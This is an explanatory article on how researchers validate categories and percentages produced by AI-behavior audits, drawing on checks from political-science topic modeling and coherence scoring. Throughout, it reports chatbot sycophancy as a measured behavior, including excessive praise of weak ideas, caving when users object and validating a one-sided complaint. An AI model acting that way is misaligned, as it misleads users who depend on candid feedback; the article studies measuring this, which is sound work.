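# Validating Machine-Found Categories in Audits of AI Behavior: The Checks Used in Computational Social Science

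## What it means to validate categories found by a machine

An audit of AI behavior is a study of what people ask an AI system in actual use, how it answers, and how often its answers go wrong in a particular way. The data are usually chatbot conversations, far too many for people to read. Researchers therefore leave most of the reading to a second language model, which summarizes or labels each conversation, and use software to sort the results into groups. This produces a list of named categories with a percentage for each.

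Political scientists ran into the same problem when they began to sort speeches and press releases with topic models. A topic model is a statistical method that finds recurring groups of words in a collection of texts and treats each group as a topic. A researcher then names each topic based on its words, such as "defense" for "troops, Iraq, deploy." Most readers see only the name and a count. Validating the category means gathering evidence that the texts counted under that name match it.

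### How an audit turns conversations into percentages

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of the same name that Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, runs on its own traffic. Its steps are typical. Analysts draw a sample of conversations, and a model answers a question about each one, such as what task the user wanted done. Software turns each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. An algorithm called k-means then forms clusters, groups of texts whose embeddings are close together. Someone picks a number k, and the algorithm places k centers. It assigns every text to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its texts, and repeats these two steps until the clusters barely change. A model writes a title and summary for each cluster based on a sample of its conversations.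 Finally, the analysts report the size of each cluster.

An invented conversation shows what can go wrong on the way. A woman asks a chatbot to polish her resignation letter. Halfway through, she mentions that her manager has been undermining her, and the chatbot, having heard only her side, agrees that the manager is a bully.

She may never enter the sample. Tamkin and colleagues left business customers out of their published results, so a letter written on a company account would not be included. If she is in the sample, the model that summarizes by task will probably write something like "user wants help editing a resignation letter". That summary omits the remark about the manager, and no later step can recover it. Tamkin and colleagues also list cruder errors in summaries, including invented details, misread slang and missed sarcasm.

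Clustering adds its own errors. K-means chooses centers to reduce the sum of squared distances between texts and their centers, without regard to what an analyst cares about. It returns k groups whether or not the conversations fall into k kinds, and it puts each conversation in exactly one group, so the resignation letter could end up with business correspondence or with career advice. Tamkin and colleagues expect poor groupings for conversations that straddle two subjects and for rare ones that resemble nothing else.

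The model then writes a title for each cluster from a sample of its members, so the title may fit the typical member and misdescribe the rest. If the model titles a cluster of 100 conversations "Edit resignation letters" but 30 of them are about cover letters, the audit will report 100 conversations about resignation letters. A title can also be so broad that it hides an important subtopic.

All of this affects the final percentage, usually without any sign of how much. To protect privacy, Clio discards clusters that contain too few accounts or conversations, so some behavior is left out entirely. The Clio paper says the tool is not useful for finding rare but serious patterns, such as a single case of extreme misuse. It treats Clio's output as a source of leads that needs further validation before anyone bases a decision on it.

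### Finding categories and counting them

The pipeline does two jobs, and they call for different checks. Discovery finds a set of categories. Measurement counts how often each one occurs.

Discovery has no single right answer. An analyst who asks for 50 clusters may get one for all job-related writing, while asking for 500 may produce a separate one for resignation letters. Either set of categories is useful if it helps someone see something in the conversations. Measurement is stricter because it starts from a codebook, a written list of categories with definitions and rules for what belongs in each. A coder, the person or model that assigns texts to those categories, can therefore be wrong about a given conversation.

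Anthropic built Clio for discovery and stresses that analysts need not know in advance what to look for. Its later study, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), started with existing categories instead. The study sorted about 38,000 conversations into nine domains, including relationships, health and parenting, which the researchers took from earlier work on advice-giving. These domains covered 98% of the conversations.

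Researchers run into trouble when they calculate percentages directly from discovered clusters, because a cluster has a center and a title but no rule for deciding whether a borderline conversation belongs. It is safer to treat the clusters as a draft codebook, write definitions for the ones worth counting, and use those definitions to classify the conversations again.

### Repeatable and right

Even with a codebook, any set of labels still has to be checked for reliability and validity. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) borrow a short question for each from earlier political scientists, "can it be repeated?" for reliability and "is it right?" for validity.

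Jacobs and Wallach's example of poor reliability is a New York City teacher with more than 26 years of experience. A statistical model that rates teachers by their students' test scores gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching probably didn't change that much. Their example of poor validity is software that selects American patients for extra care. The software predicts how much each patient will cost and treats cost as a stand-in for need, but people with worse access to care run up lower bills for the same illness. In one such model, only 18% of the patients selected were Black, far fewer than the country's health disparities would lead one to expect. The software can still be reliable, because it would select the same patients each time it ran on the same records.

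The second kind of failure is the main concern with language models. A model that misreads sarcasm will tend to misread it the same way on every run, so repeating the run is unlikely to reveal the error. Intercoder reliability, the extent to which independent coders give the same text the same label, is a tougher test than repetition, but coders who share a misunderstanding will still agree.

No single number settles validity. Jacobs and Wallach call it a matter of degree, which researchers support with several separate kinds of evidence.

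### From "sycophancy" to a percentage

A label can only be correct relative to a definition, and definitions of AI behavior are often loose. In *Measurement Validity* (2001), the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier describe four levels, from a broad idea to a number. The first is the background concept, the whole range of meanings people attach to a word. A researcher narrows this to the second level, a systematized concept, which is an explicit definition. The third level is the indicators, which are the procedures for scoring cases, and the fourth is the scores.

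*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts this scheme to generative AI. In this version, an indicator is a variable that belongs to the definition, such as how many times a reply likens a social group to animals. The measurement instrument is whatever is used for scoring, such as guidelines for human coders, a classifier, or a rule for adding up the results.

"Sycophancy" shows why the levels matter. In ordinary English it means servile flattery to win favor. AI researchers use it for models that adapt their answers to please the user, even when those answers are flawed. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker et al., 2025) reviews the literature and identifies five ways of measuring it. Researchers gave the model a description of the user and checked whether its opinions shifted; asked "Are you sure?" after a correct answer; planted misleading keywords;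 paired an image with a false statement about it; or had another language model judge the replies.

Newer benchmarks vary more in what they measure. As *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts, ELEPHANT tests for excessive validation of users' desired self-image. Another benchmark, SycoDrift, annotates each user claim for validity, stakes and openness, so that a grader (a language model prompted to score another model's output) can distinguish deserved from undeserved agreement. A model could do well on one of these benchmarks and badly on the other without contradiction.

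Anthropic's guidance study covers all the levels. The researchers defined sycophancy as agreeing excessively with a person's perspective instead of challenging it. They chose four signs: whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit, and spoke frankly. The instrument was a grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It classified Claude as sycophantic in 9% of guidance conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

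Each move down the levels involves a choice that researchers could have made differently. For example, a reply may lavishly praise a weak business plan but stand by a cost estimate that the user disputes. The reply shows one sign of the behavior but not another, so the overall verdict depends on how the instrument combines the signs. Wallach and colleagues want researchers to settle such rules as part of the definition, before anyone builds a classifier.

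Critics could also object to the 38% in two different ways. Adcock and Collier illustrate the difference with Mexico before 2000, which a democracy index might score at 5 out of 10. Someone who finds that score wrong may think the scorers misapplied the index's definition, or may accept the scoring but think the definition leaves out something essential to democracy. For conversations about spirituality, one critic might say that the grader marked some as sycophantic even though Claude pushed back. Another might say that going along with a user's religious outlook is courtesy, and that a good definition of sycophancy would exclude it. Checking labels by hand against the codebook can answer the first objection, but the second requires an argument about the concept.

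According to Wallach and colleagues, machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument, which makes the two objections hard to separate. Their examples include two well-known tests for stereotypes that relied on crowdworkers, who had only a general definition and had to decide for themselves whether a factually true generalization about a group was a stereotype.

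An instrument can also measure something besides the intended concept. SycEval, a sycophancy benchmark, scripts a user's objection and records whether the model gives way. It reported that objections raised before the model answers cause it to give way more often than objections raised afterwards. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, noticed that at the two mildest strengths of objection, only the "before" version named a specific alternative answer. They wrote the missing "after" version that also named one. Naming an answer raised the rate at which models followed the user by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. With naming held equal, the timing effect reversed in three of the five model conditions they tested. The conclusion about timing can therefore be wrong even if every label correctly records whether the model gave way.

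Batzner and colleagues' more basic criticism was that none of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceive the behavior as sycophantic. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) partly fills that gap with a rating scale developed on three samples totalling 877 people. The ratings separated into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Excitement was associated with favorable impressions of the model, and obsequiousness with unfavorable ones. A single sycophancy percentage may therefore combine behavior that people like with behavior they dislike.

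### Measuring agreement between a person and a model

Suppose the definition of sycophancy is settled, and a person and a model each read the same 1,000 conversations looking for it. Each flags 20 conversations, and 10 of these are the same.

| | Model flags | Model does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person flags | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Person does not flag | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

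They gave the same verdict on 10 + 970 = 980 conversations, so raw agreement is 98%. Nearly all of that agreement comes from the 970 conversations that neither flagged. A model that flagged nothing would also agree with this person 98% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ the agreement to expect if both coders kept their flagging rates but scattered their flags at random. Here both would flag the same conversation with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, and both would pass it over with probability 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604. Chance agreement is the sum, 96.08%, which gives

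κ = (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) = 0.0192 / 0.0392 ≈ 0.49

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The model that flags nothing scores 0. The same raw agreement would mean much more if sycophancy were common. With 500 flags each and an overlap of 490, raw agreement is again 98%, but chance agreement falls to 50% and kappa is 0.96.

Cohen's version compares two coders. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more, taking Pₒ as the average share of coder pairs that agree on a text and computing Pₑ from everyone's labels pooled together. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

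α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected between two labels drawn at random from the whole pool. In the example, Dₒ is 0.02. The pool holds 2,000 labels, of which 40 are flags, so Dₑ = 2 × 40 × 1,960 / (2,000 × 1,999) ≈ 0.0392, and alpha is also about 0.49. Researchers often prefer alpha because it works with missing labels and any number of coders, and because on ordered scales it can treat small disagreements as less serious than large ones.

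Kappa and alpha treat the coders as equals. If there is reason to trust the person's labels, two other measures say more about the model's mistakes:

precision = correctly flagged texts / all flagged texts

recall = correctly flagged texts / all true cases

Precision and recall both equal 10/20, or 50%, in the example. Half of the items the model flagged were wrong, and it missed half of the items that belonged to the category. Many papers combine the two measures into an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here is 0.50. This is close to kappa because F1 and kappa converge as a category becomes rare.

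The model's labels and the person's labels would both give a sycophancy rate of 2%. The model's rate is correct even though half the conversations it flagged are not sycophantic, because it missed an equal number that are. These errors cancel by luck. With a recall of 90% and a precision of 30%, the model's labels would give three times the true rate. Researchers can correct a percentage for labeling error only if they have first estimated that error, which takes a lot of reading when the behavior is rare. A random sample of 100 conversations would contain about two true cases. Reading only the flagged conversations takes much less time, but it lets researchers estimate only precision, not recall.

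How high kappa should be depends partly on how well people agree with one another. Gupta and colleagues had four annotators label 48 replies without seeing the grader's verdicts. The grader's kappa against the annotators' majority was 0.70, while pairs of annotators averaged 0.63. On the replies that all four annotators labeled alike, the grader's kappa was 0.93. The grader therefore disagreed with the majority mostly on replies that the annotators also disagreed about. That is about as well as a grader can be expected to do, although 48 replies is a small sample.

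### Blind coding and label review

The annotators in that test coded blind, meaning they could not see the model's label. In label review, which takes less work, people see the model's output and say whether it is acceptable. Write-ups may describe both procedures as human validation, but the two produce very different numbers.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured the difference in an experiment with 410 annotators. The main material was 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, which annotators labeled using a codebook of 20 labels. Five people read each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Some groups worked unaided, while others saw labels that GPT-4 had suggested, either as text beside the excerpt or already highlighted in the form.

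Without suggestions, the overlap between the human majority's labels and GPT-4's was 40%. With suggestions, it was 81 to 87%, depending on how the form presented them. GPT-4's average F1 score, measured against the human labels, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 because the human labels changed, while GPT-4's stayed the same. The count for "basing decisions on data", the rarest personal motive for vaccination in the unaided labels, also rose from 4 to 19 in the assisted ones.

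To prefer the assisted labels, a researcher needs independent grounds for thinking that the model labels these excerpts better than people do, and label review cannot provide them. The suggestions may have helped annotators notice things they would otherwise have missed. Annotators who saw them reported more confidence and failed attention checks no more often than the unaided group, so they were not simply clicking through. Crowdworkers may also be easier to sway than specialists, as Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge, but expertise seems to offer limited protection. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), by Choi, Akter and colleagues, expert annotators' agreement with a model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% once they saw its suggestions.

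Reviewing suggested labels also inflates intercoder reliability, because every annotator sees the same suggestions. In the New York data, unanimous agreement among the five annotators rose from 8% to 38% when the suggested labels were already highlighted. A second model is also a poor substitute for blind coders. Llama, an open-weight model from Meta, applied the codebook more as GPT-4 did than as people did, scoring 0.62 against GPT-4's labels but only 0.44 against those of unaided people.

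Label review is a quick way to catch absurd labels and find definitions that the model misapplies, but it is weak evidence of accuracy. A check on an unrepresentative sample is also weak evidence. Anthropic's researchers checked a small subset of their grader's verdicts by hand, using conversations that users had chosen to share through a feedback button. People who press that button may well differ from those who do not, so even a good result would be weak evidence for the 38% figure for spirituality.

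### Four principles from political science

Most of this was familiar to political scientists before language models could label anything. Grimmer and Stewart, in *Text as Data* (2013), a guide to automated text analysis for their field, condensed the experience into four principles:

1. All quantitative models of language are wrong, but some are useful.
2. Automated methods augment human readers and do not replace them.
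3. There is no globally best method for automated text analysis.
4. Validate, validate, validate.

First, Grimmer and Stewart judge a method by how well it does a particular research task, even if its picture of language is crude. Topic models typically ignore word order, even though everyone's writing depends on it, yet they can sort speeches by subject well enough for many purposes. This leads to the second point, that if a model is wrong somewhere, a person has to read texts to find out where.

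Grimmer and Stewart defend the third by arguing that collections of texts differ, as do the questions researchers bring to them. Someone who already has categories can use a supervised method, which learns from hand-labeled examples and applies the same categories to new texts, but never proposes new ones. Someone without categories can use an unsupervised method, such as a topic model or clustering, which may well propose new ones but may not return any that the researcher had in mind. Grimmer and Stewart think it is a mistake to ask which approach is better, because the two do different jobs and work well in sequence. A method that did well on newspaper articles may also do badly on Senate speeches, so researchers need to test it on the texts they are studying, even if it has worked well elsewhere.

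That is why the fourth principle is a repeated command. How to validate depends on the method. Researchers test a supervised method by checking whether it reproduces careful hand coding on texts that were not used to train it. An unsupervised method has no hand coding to compare against, so Grimmer and Stewart ask researchers to combine evidence from experiments with human readers, knowledge of the subject and statistics to show that the categories are as credible as ones people defined in advance. An audit that clusters conversations and then reports percentages needs both kinds of test.

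## Topics in U.S. Senate speeches: the checks political scientists established

In *How to analyze political attention with minimal assumptions and costs*, Quinn, Monroe and colleagues (2010) built one of the first topic models in political science to study what U.S. senators talked about from 1997 to 2004 and how their attention shifted. Their database held more than 118,000 speeches, totaling 70 million words, from the Congressional Record, the official transcript of debates. One person reading 250 words a minute, forty hours a week, would need more than two years to read the speeches once.

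Political scientists have no full set of hand labels to check the topics against, so they look for several kinds of evidence, which they call semantic, convergent, discriminant, predictive and hypothesis validity. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) applies a similar scheme to language models and cites Quinn and colleagues' article as one source for that scheme.

### From word counts to topics

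A topic model works from word choice. In a simple version, each topic has its own rate of using every word, and each speech belongs to one topic. The probability that a speech belongs to topic k is then

P(k | speech) ∝ πₖ × ∏ θₖᵥ^nᵥ

Here πₖ is the share of all speeches in topic k, θₖᵥ is the rate at which word v appears in that topic, and nᵥ is the number of times the word appears in the speech. The symbol ∏ means multiplying the terms for all the words.

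Suppose there are two equally common topics, war and the budget. Speeches about war use "troops" once in 100 words and "budget" once in 500. Speeches about the budget use "troops" once in 2,000 words and "budget" once in 50. A senator says "troops" twice and "budget" once, and every other word in the speech is equally common in both topics. Multiplying the rates for those three words gives 0.01² × 0.002 = 0.0000002 for the war topic and 0.0005² × 0.02 = 0.000000005 for the budget topic. The first number is 40 times the second, so the probability that the speech belongs to the war topic is about 98%.

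The software estimates these rates from the speeches. It starts with a rough guess, assigns the speeches to topics, recalculates each topic's rates from its speeches, and repeats the last two steps, much as k-means moves its centers.

Quinn and colleagues stress that their method estimates the substance of the topics, their keywords and how they nest, while earlier methods had to assume more. But in models of this kind, the researcher usually sets the number of topics, often after fitting several versions and reading the results.

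Even a small set of documents can be grouped in too many ways to compare one by one. Grimmer and King (2011), in *General Purpose Computer-Assisted Clustering and Conceptualization*, calculate that 13 short biographies of presidents can be grouped in 27,644,437 ways. One grouping they show separates Reagan and the two Bushes from everyone else, and another splits the presidents by date, with Roosevelt to Carter in one group and Reagan to Obama in the other. Both make sense, so a sensible-looking result is weak evidence that a grouping suits a particular study.

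### Do the texts in a topic belong together?

A topic has semantic validity if its words and texts share a meaning that matches its name. Imagine that a model of Senate speeches returns a topic with the keywords "troops", "Iraq" and "deploy", and that a researcher names it "going to war". The keywords fit the name. But speeches drawn at random from the topic might include tributes to fallen soldiers and arguments over military pay, which use many of the same words. The researcher therefore has to read speeches as well as keywords, including speeches that the model was unsure about. (A related test, word intrusion, slips a foreign word into the list of keywords to see whether people can spot it.)

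The relations between topics also help show whether a researcher has named them correctly. Software can merge the two topics with the most similar word use, then the next two, and so on until it has built a tree. A topic named "Going to war" should join one about the military budget well before it joins one about farm subsidies. If it first joins a topic made up of tributes to constituents, the researcher has probably misnamed it. Quinn and colleagues describe their own categories as "both distinctive and meaningfully interrelated".

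A model might title a cluster of chatbot conversations "Help with U.S. tax returns". Reading conversations from the cluster matters even more here, because there may be no keywords to inspect, only a title and a summary. People would draw conversations at random from both the middle and the edge of the cluster and count how many users wanted help with a return. Some may have wanted an essay on tax policy or answers to accounting homework.

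Neighboring clusters are weaker evidence here if the audit used the same embeddings to form and arrange the clusters. Two clusters might then be neighbors because the embeddings reflect something irrelevant, such as a formal tone. To check, people would have to judge which clusters are related without seeing the map.

### Agreement with other measures, and difference from related concepts

Convergent validity requires a second measurement of the same concept. For "going to war", that could be a sample of speeches coded by hand. A researcher could also count Senate votes on military action, but this comparison is looser because senators can talk for weeks about something that never comes to a vote. Speeches on the topic and votes should rise and fall together, but not match month by month.

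The second measurement must also be trustworthy. Desai and colleagues found that researchers often compared a language model's labels with those of an off-the-shelf tool that nobody had validated for the task. Agreement with such a tool is weak evidence that the labels are correct. For the tax cluster, the best comparison is with blind coding of a random sample of all conversations, including those outside the cluster, so that auditors can estimate recall as well as precision.

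A measure has discriminant validity if it can be told apart from measures of related concepts. Congress debates military spending every year, whether or not a war is likely. If the "going to war" topic rises as much during those debates as when senators are deciding whether to use force, it measures military talk in general, though it might still be useful under that name.

Desai and colleagues suggest a way to run this check on a language model. In their hypothetical example, a model labels survey answers by how safe people feel in their neighborhood. The researcher gives it answers in which people complain about the neighborhood but raise no safety concerns. If the model labels these answers as fear, it is picking up general dissatisfaction.

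The same design would suit an audit of sycophancy. Researchers would collect conversations in which the user is right and the chatbot agrees, using subjects such as arithmetic where they can check the answer. A grader that flags many of these replies is measuring agreement rather than sycophancy. An audit that used it would report more sycophancy whenever users happened to be right more often, even if the chatbot's behavior stayed the same.

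### Outside events and known hypotheses

In studies of political attention, a topic has predictive validity if it rises when events outside the texts should make it rise. The Senate debated and passed a resolution authorizing force against Iraq in October 2002, so a topic called "going to war" that stayed flat that month would be hard to defend. Desai and colleagues define predictive validity more broadly, as a correlation with any outside quantity that should be related to the measure, such as whether the street lamps work in their neighborhood example.

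The tax cluster is easy to test this way because it should grow before the American filing deadline in mid-April and shrink afterwards. A British equivalent should peak before the online filing deadline at the end of January. A cluster that actually held general questions about money would be unlikely to grow and shrink around both deadlines.

The analyst should look at counts as well as percentages, because a topic's percentage also depends on how much of the sample is about other topics. If 2,000 out of 100,000 conversations are about tax returns, the share is 2%. If exams then bring in 25,000 extra conversations about homework, the share falls to 1.6%, although the number of tax conversations hasn't changed. In the same way, a long Senate debate on one topic can lower the percentages for other topics.

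For the chatbot's own behavior, the most useful outside event is often a change of model. If a developer retrains a chatbot to flatter users less, and separate tests confirm that it does, the sycophancy rate in an audit should fall when the new version arrives. This evidence is less clean than a tax deadline because the new version may attract different users or write in a style that the grader scores more favorably. Running both versions on the same prompts would rule out a difference in users, and blind coding of both sets of replies would help with the difference in style.

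A measure has hypothesis validity if it gives sensible results when a researcher uses it to test a claim they already have good reason to believe. For example, one might expect senators on the Armed Services Committee to speak about war more than their colleagues do. If the "going to war" topic showed no such difference, either the topic or the expectation would be wrong, and the researcher could not tell which from the result alone. This check therefore works best with well-established claims.

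AI research has few of those, but experiments can supply some. Gupta and colleagues found that models gave way to users more often when an objection named a specific alternative answer. An audit that labels real conversations for "giving way" could look for the same difference. Finding it would be encouraging, but not finding it might only mean that real users behave differently from scripted ones. Researchers who keep adjusting a measure until it confirms a hypothesis also can no longer use it to test that hypothesis.

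### Rating pairs of documents

These checks suit a category that already has a name and a claim attached to it. Grimmer and King wanted to evaluate a whole clustering at the discovery stage, and they objected to the two usual ways of doing so.

Grimmer and King criticize two ways of evaluating clusters. The first is to measure how similar the texts within each cluster are, compared with texts in different clusters. They argue that if this were the goal, an algorithm could simply optimize the measure, and a good score would not expose the result to being proved wrong. The second is to compare the clusters with categories that people made by hand. Grimmer and King accept that people can sort texts into a small number of given categories, but they doubt that anyone can pick the best set of categories out of millions.

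So they gave people an easier job. Software draws some pairs of documents from the same cluster and others from different clusters. Coders who don't know which are which rate each pair as unrelated (1), loosely related (2) or closely related (3). The score is

cluster quality = mean rating of same-cluster pairs − mean rating of different-cluster pairs

Suppose coders rate three same-cluster pairs 3, 3 and 2, and three different-cluster pairs 1, 2 and 1. The means are 2.67 and 1.33, so the score, which is the difference between them, is 1.33. The highest possible score is 2. A score of 0 means that, as far as the coders can tell, the clusters group texts no better than chance.

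Grimmer and King ran the test on three collections that already had hand-made categories:

- 200 press releases from Senator Frank Lautenberg, which he and his staff had sorted into 24 categories
- 213 sentences and part-sentences from President George W. Bush's 2002 State of the Union address, which the Policy Agendas Project, a long-running effort to code political texts, had sorted into 19 categories
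- 250 Reuters financial stories, in 22 categories that computer scientists often use as a gold standard

They used 25 pairs for each collection, 13 from the same cluster and 12 from different ones, and averaged the ratings of many coders. Their clustering scored higher than the hand-made categories all three times. The coders did not need to be specialists, since in pretests the average ratings of ten graduate students and of online crowdworkers correlated at 0.99.

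In the Bush address, the largest cluster held statements responding to the September 11 attacks, many of them religious or patriotic and without immediate policy content. The Policy Agendas Project, whose categories were made by hand, had put those statements in a large "other" category. Grimmer and King conclude only that the project's data held more information than its categories conveyed. They do not conclude that its scheme was wrong.

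Grimmer and King's software maps the output of many clustering methods, and a person browses the map and picks a grouping. In this experiment, Grimmer and King picked the groupings themselves but did not rate them. The results therefore do not show that an unattended algorithm beats human categories. An audit that runs k-means once and accepts the result skips the human choice that this experiment tested.

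The pair test also provides little evidence about any single category. With 13 same-cluster pairs and 24 clusters, at least 11 clusters contribute no such pair. To test the tax cluster, an auditor would draw many pairs from inside it and compare them with pairs that join a tax conversation to one from a neighboring cluster, such as small-business bookkeeping. Conversations paired at random from different clusters would mostly be too easy to tell apart, like a tax question and a request for a poem.

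The instructions to coders would also need to change. A coder rating general similarity might give two sycophantic replies a 1 because one is about a business plan and the other is about a marriage. For a cluster based on behavior, coders should rate how similarly the chatbot treats the user. Even then, coders never see the cluster's title, so a cluster of cover letters wrongly titled "Edit resignation letters" could get an excellent score.

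Coherent clusters can still be uninformative, so Grimmer and King ran a second experiment with two scholars who had each spent months reading their own collections, one on immigration and one on media coverage of genetic testing. Each scholar compared six clusterings, including two that Grimmer and King had picked, in pairs and chose the more informative of each pair. Both scholars preferred one of the two picks to all the other clusterings. The other pick did less well, coming fourth out of six for immigration. Two scholars are a very small sample, but an AI company could easily repeat the exercise by asking, for example, its child-safety staff which of several clusterings they found informative.

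### Why one kind of evidence is not enough

A bad measure can pass most of these checks. Suppose the "going to war" topic actually captures all talk about the military. Its keywords look right, it is close to the budget topic, it rises along with votes on military action, and it jumps in October 2002. Only the discriminant check is likely to reveal the problem. Now suppose the topic captures only speeches against the war. It is coherent, excludes the yearly spending debates, and also jumps in October 2002. The comparison with hand coding reveals the problem, because the topic misses every senator who spoke in favor of the war.

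Hand coding alone is not enough either. Desai and colleagues warn that researchers who only compare new measurements with earlier ones can carry poor definitions forward.

Running every check takes time, and *Topics, Concepts, and Measurement* (2022) finds that extensive validation of topic models has become increasingly rare in political science, or at least that researchers don't report it systematically.

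### Explanations made up afterwards

A skeptic could object that much of this evidence is too easy to find, because people are good at explaining things after the fact. They can usually think of a name for a list of keywords and find an event to match a peak in a graph. Grimmer and King acknowledge that claims about discovery can easily become unfalsifiable, and that some statisticians have dismissed this whole use of unsupervised methods as unscientific.

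The years from 1997 to 2004 contain 96 months. Suppose 40 of them include an event that could explain a rise in talk about war, such as a bombing, a vote or an anniversary. Even if a topic's three busiest months fell at random, there would be about an 80% chance that at least one of them matched an event. If the researcher had named a single month in advance, there would be only about a 3% chance that it was among the three busiest.

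Researchers can answer this objection by fixing their predictions before looking at the test data. Grimmer and King recommend setting aside a random part of the collection at the start, so that an idea formed on one part can fail on the other. They took a similar approach with their own discovery. According to a well-known theory, members of Congress seek reelection by claiming credit, advertising themselves and taking positions. In Lautenberg's press releases, Grimmer and King noticed a fourth activity, which they called partisan taunting. They then measured how common it was in new texts, derived a new hypothesis about it, and ran a test that could have proved the hypothesis wrong.

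To test predictions about events, it is better to hold back a later period than to split the data at random. A random split of a year's conversations puts the same April in both halves, so an analyst who has seen tax questions rise in one half already knows they will rise in the other. Before looking at the data from the later period, the analyst would write down which cluster should rise, when and by how much, and what result would count as a failure.

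The prediction should also be one that a rival interpretation would get wrong. A cluster of general questions about money might well grow in April too, so growth in April alone would be weak evidence for the title "Help with U.S. tax returns". A stricter test is to predict that questions about mortgages and savings will stay out of the cluster during those weeks. If the prediction fails, the analyst can rename or redefine the category, but will then need new conversations to test it on.

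## Topic coherence scores: an automatic check that stopped matching human judgment

Researchers have to design new checks against outside events or hand coding for each study. Computer scientists who develop topic models wanted a test they could run on any collection of documents to compare models. At first they used held-out likelihood, which meant fitting a model to most of the documents and calculating how probable it made the words in the rest. A model with a high likelihood predicts new text well, but nobody had shown that its topics also make sense to people.

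### Spotting the word that does not belong

*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) tested this with a game called word intrusion. A person sees six words in random order. Five are the most probable words in one topic, and the sixth, the intruder, is improbable in that topic but common in another. Most people quickly pick "apple" out of dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow. They can only guess when the words are car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue and Zaire. A topic's score is the share of people who find the intruder.

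A second game, topic intrusion, tests whether the model has matched topics to documents sensibly. The person reads a document's title and opening sentences, then sees four topics, each shown as a list of eight words. Three are the model's top topics for that document, and the person has to pick out the fourth.

Chang and colleagues fitted three kinds of topic model to 8,447 New York Times articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 or 150 topics each. Eight crowdworkers did each task. The correlated topic model, which allows for topics that tend to occur together, usually had the best likelihood but the worst intrusion scores. Across all models, word-intrusion scores tended to fall as likelihood rose.

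One reason may be that models with many topics divide them too finely for people to see the theme. Another is that the correlated topic model produces related topics, so the intruder may come from a topic close to the one being tested. Part of the low score would then come from the task being harder. But some topics were plainly muddled. One contained committee, legislation, proposal, republican and taxis, and seven of the eight people took "taxis" for the intruder.

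### A formula that agreed with people

Paying people to play these games after every change to a model was slow and expensive. Lau, Newman and Baldwin (2014), in *Machine Reading Tea Leaves*, looked for a formula that would give similar answers. The one that caught on was normalized pointwise mutual information, or NPMI, which measures how much more often two words occur near each other than chance would predict:

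NPMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] / −log P(a, b)

To estimate the probabilities, software slides a short window, usually ten words long, across a large reference collection such as Wikipedia. P(a) is the share of windows that contain word a, and P(a, b) is the share that contain both words. Suppose "storm" and "hurricane" each appear in one window in 1,000 and appear together in one in 10,000. By chance, they would appear together in only one window in a million, so they do so 100 times as often as expected. Their NPMI is log 100 / log 10,000, or 0.5. Two words that only appear together score 1, unrelated words score 0, and words that never appear together score −1. A topic's score is the sum or average of the NPMI values for all pairs of its top words (45 pairs for ten words).

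Without the division by −log P(a, b), common words would get unfairly low scores. For example, people rated the topics "album, band, music, release, song" and "cell, hormone, insulin, muscle, receptor" as equally coherent. The unnormalized formula scored the music topic far lower, while NPMI gave the two topics similar scores.

Lau and colleagues reused the topics from Chang and colleagues' experiment and also had crowdworkers rate them on a three-point scale. When they averaged the scores for each model, NPMI correlated with the ratings at 0.90 for Wikipedia and 0.98 for the Times, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Its correlations with word intrusion were 0.93 and 0.87. Each of these figures is based on only nine models. For single topics, NPMI correlated with the ratings at 0.64 and 0.74, about as well as one person's ratings matched everyone else's.

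The two human tests didn't always give the same result. People rated one topic about companies as highly coherent, but only a quarter of them found the intruder, because the topic also contained the stray word "loch", which looked more out of place. In other cases, everyone found the intruder in an incoherent topic because the intruder was so unlike the other words. Still, the automatic formula matched human judgments well on the three older kinds of model on which Lau and colleagues had tested it.

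### What happened when the models changed

Developers adopted the score and stopped asking people to judge their models' topics. In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) surveyed forty papers that introduced neural topic models, which learn topics with neural networks. All forty claimed more coherent topics than an earlier model, and none reported a systematic human evaluation. Of the papers that used automatic coherence scores, only 28% named the reference collection, which is needed to reproduce the score. Several counted words as neighbors if they appeared anywhere in the same document, a setting that nobody had compared with human judgment.

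Hoyle and colleagues then ran the missing test. They fitted three models, with fifty topics each, to Wikipedia and New York Times articles. The models were latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), the standard classical method, and two neural models, D-VAE and ETM. For each model they tried 164 settings and kept the version with the highest NPMI. At least fifteen crowdworkers judged each sampled topic, by word intrusion or on a three-point scale. Hoyle and colleagues had calculated that the eight people per topic in the earlier experiments were too few to detect differences between models reliably.

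D-VAE clearly scored highest on NPMI, and LDA was clearly second. The human results were much closer, and no model was consistently best. D-VAE did better on intrusion, and LDA on ratings. Average intrusion scores were all between 70% and 80%, and average ratings were between 2.5 and 2.8 out of 3.

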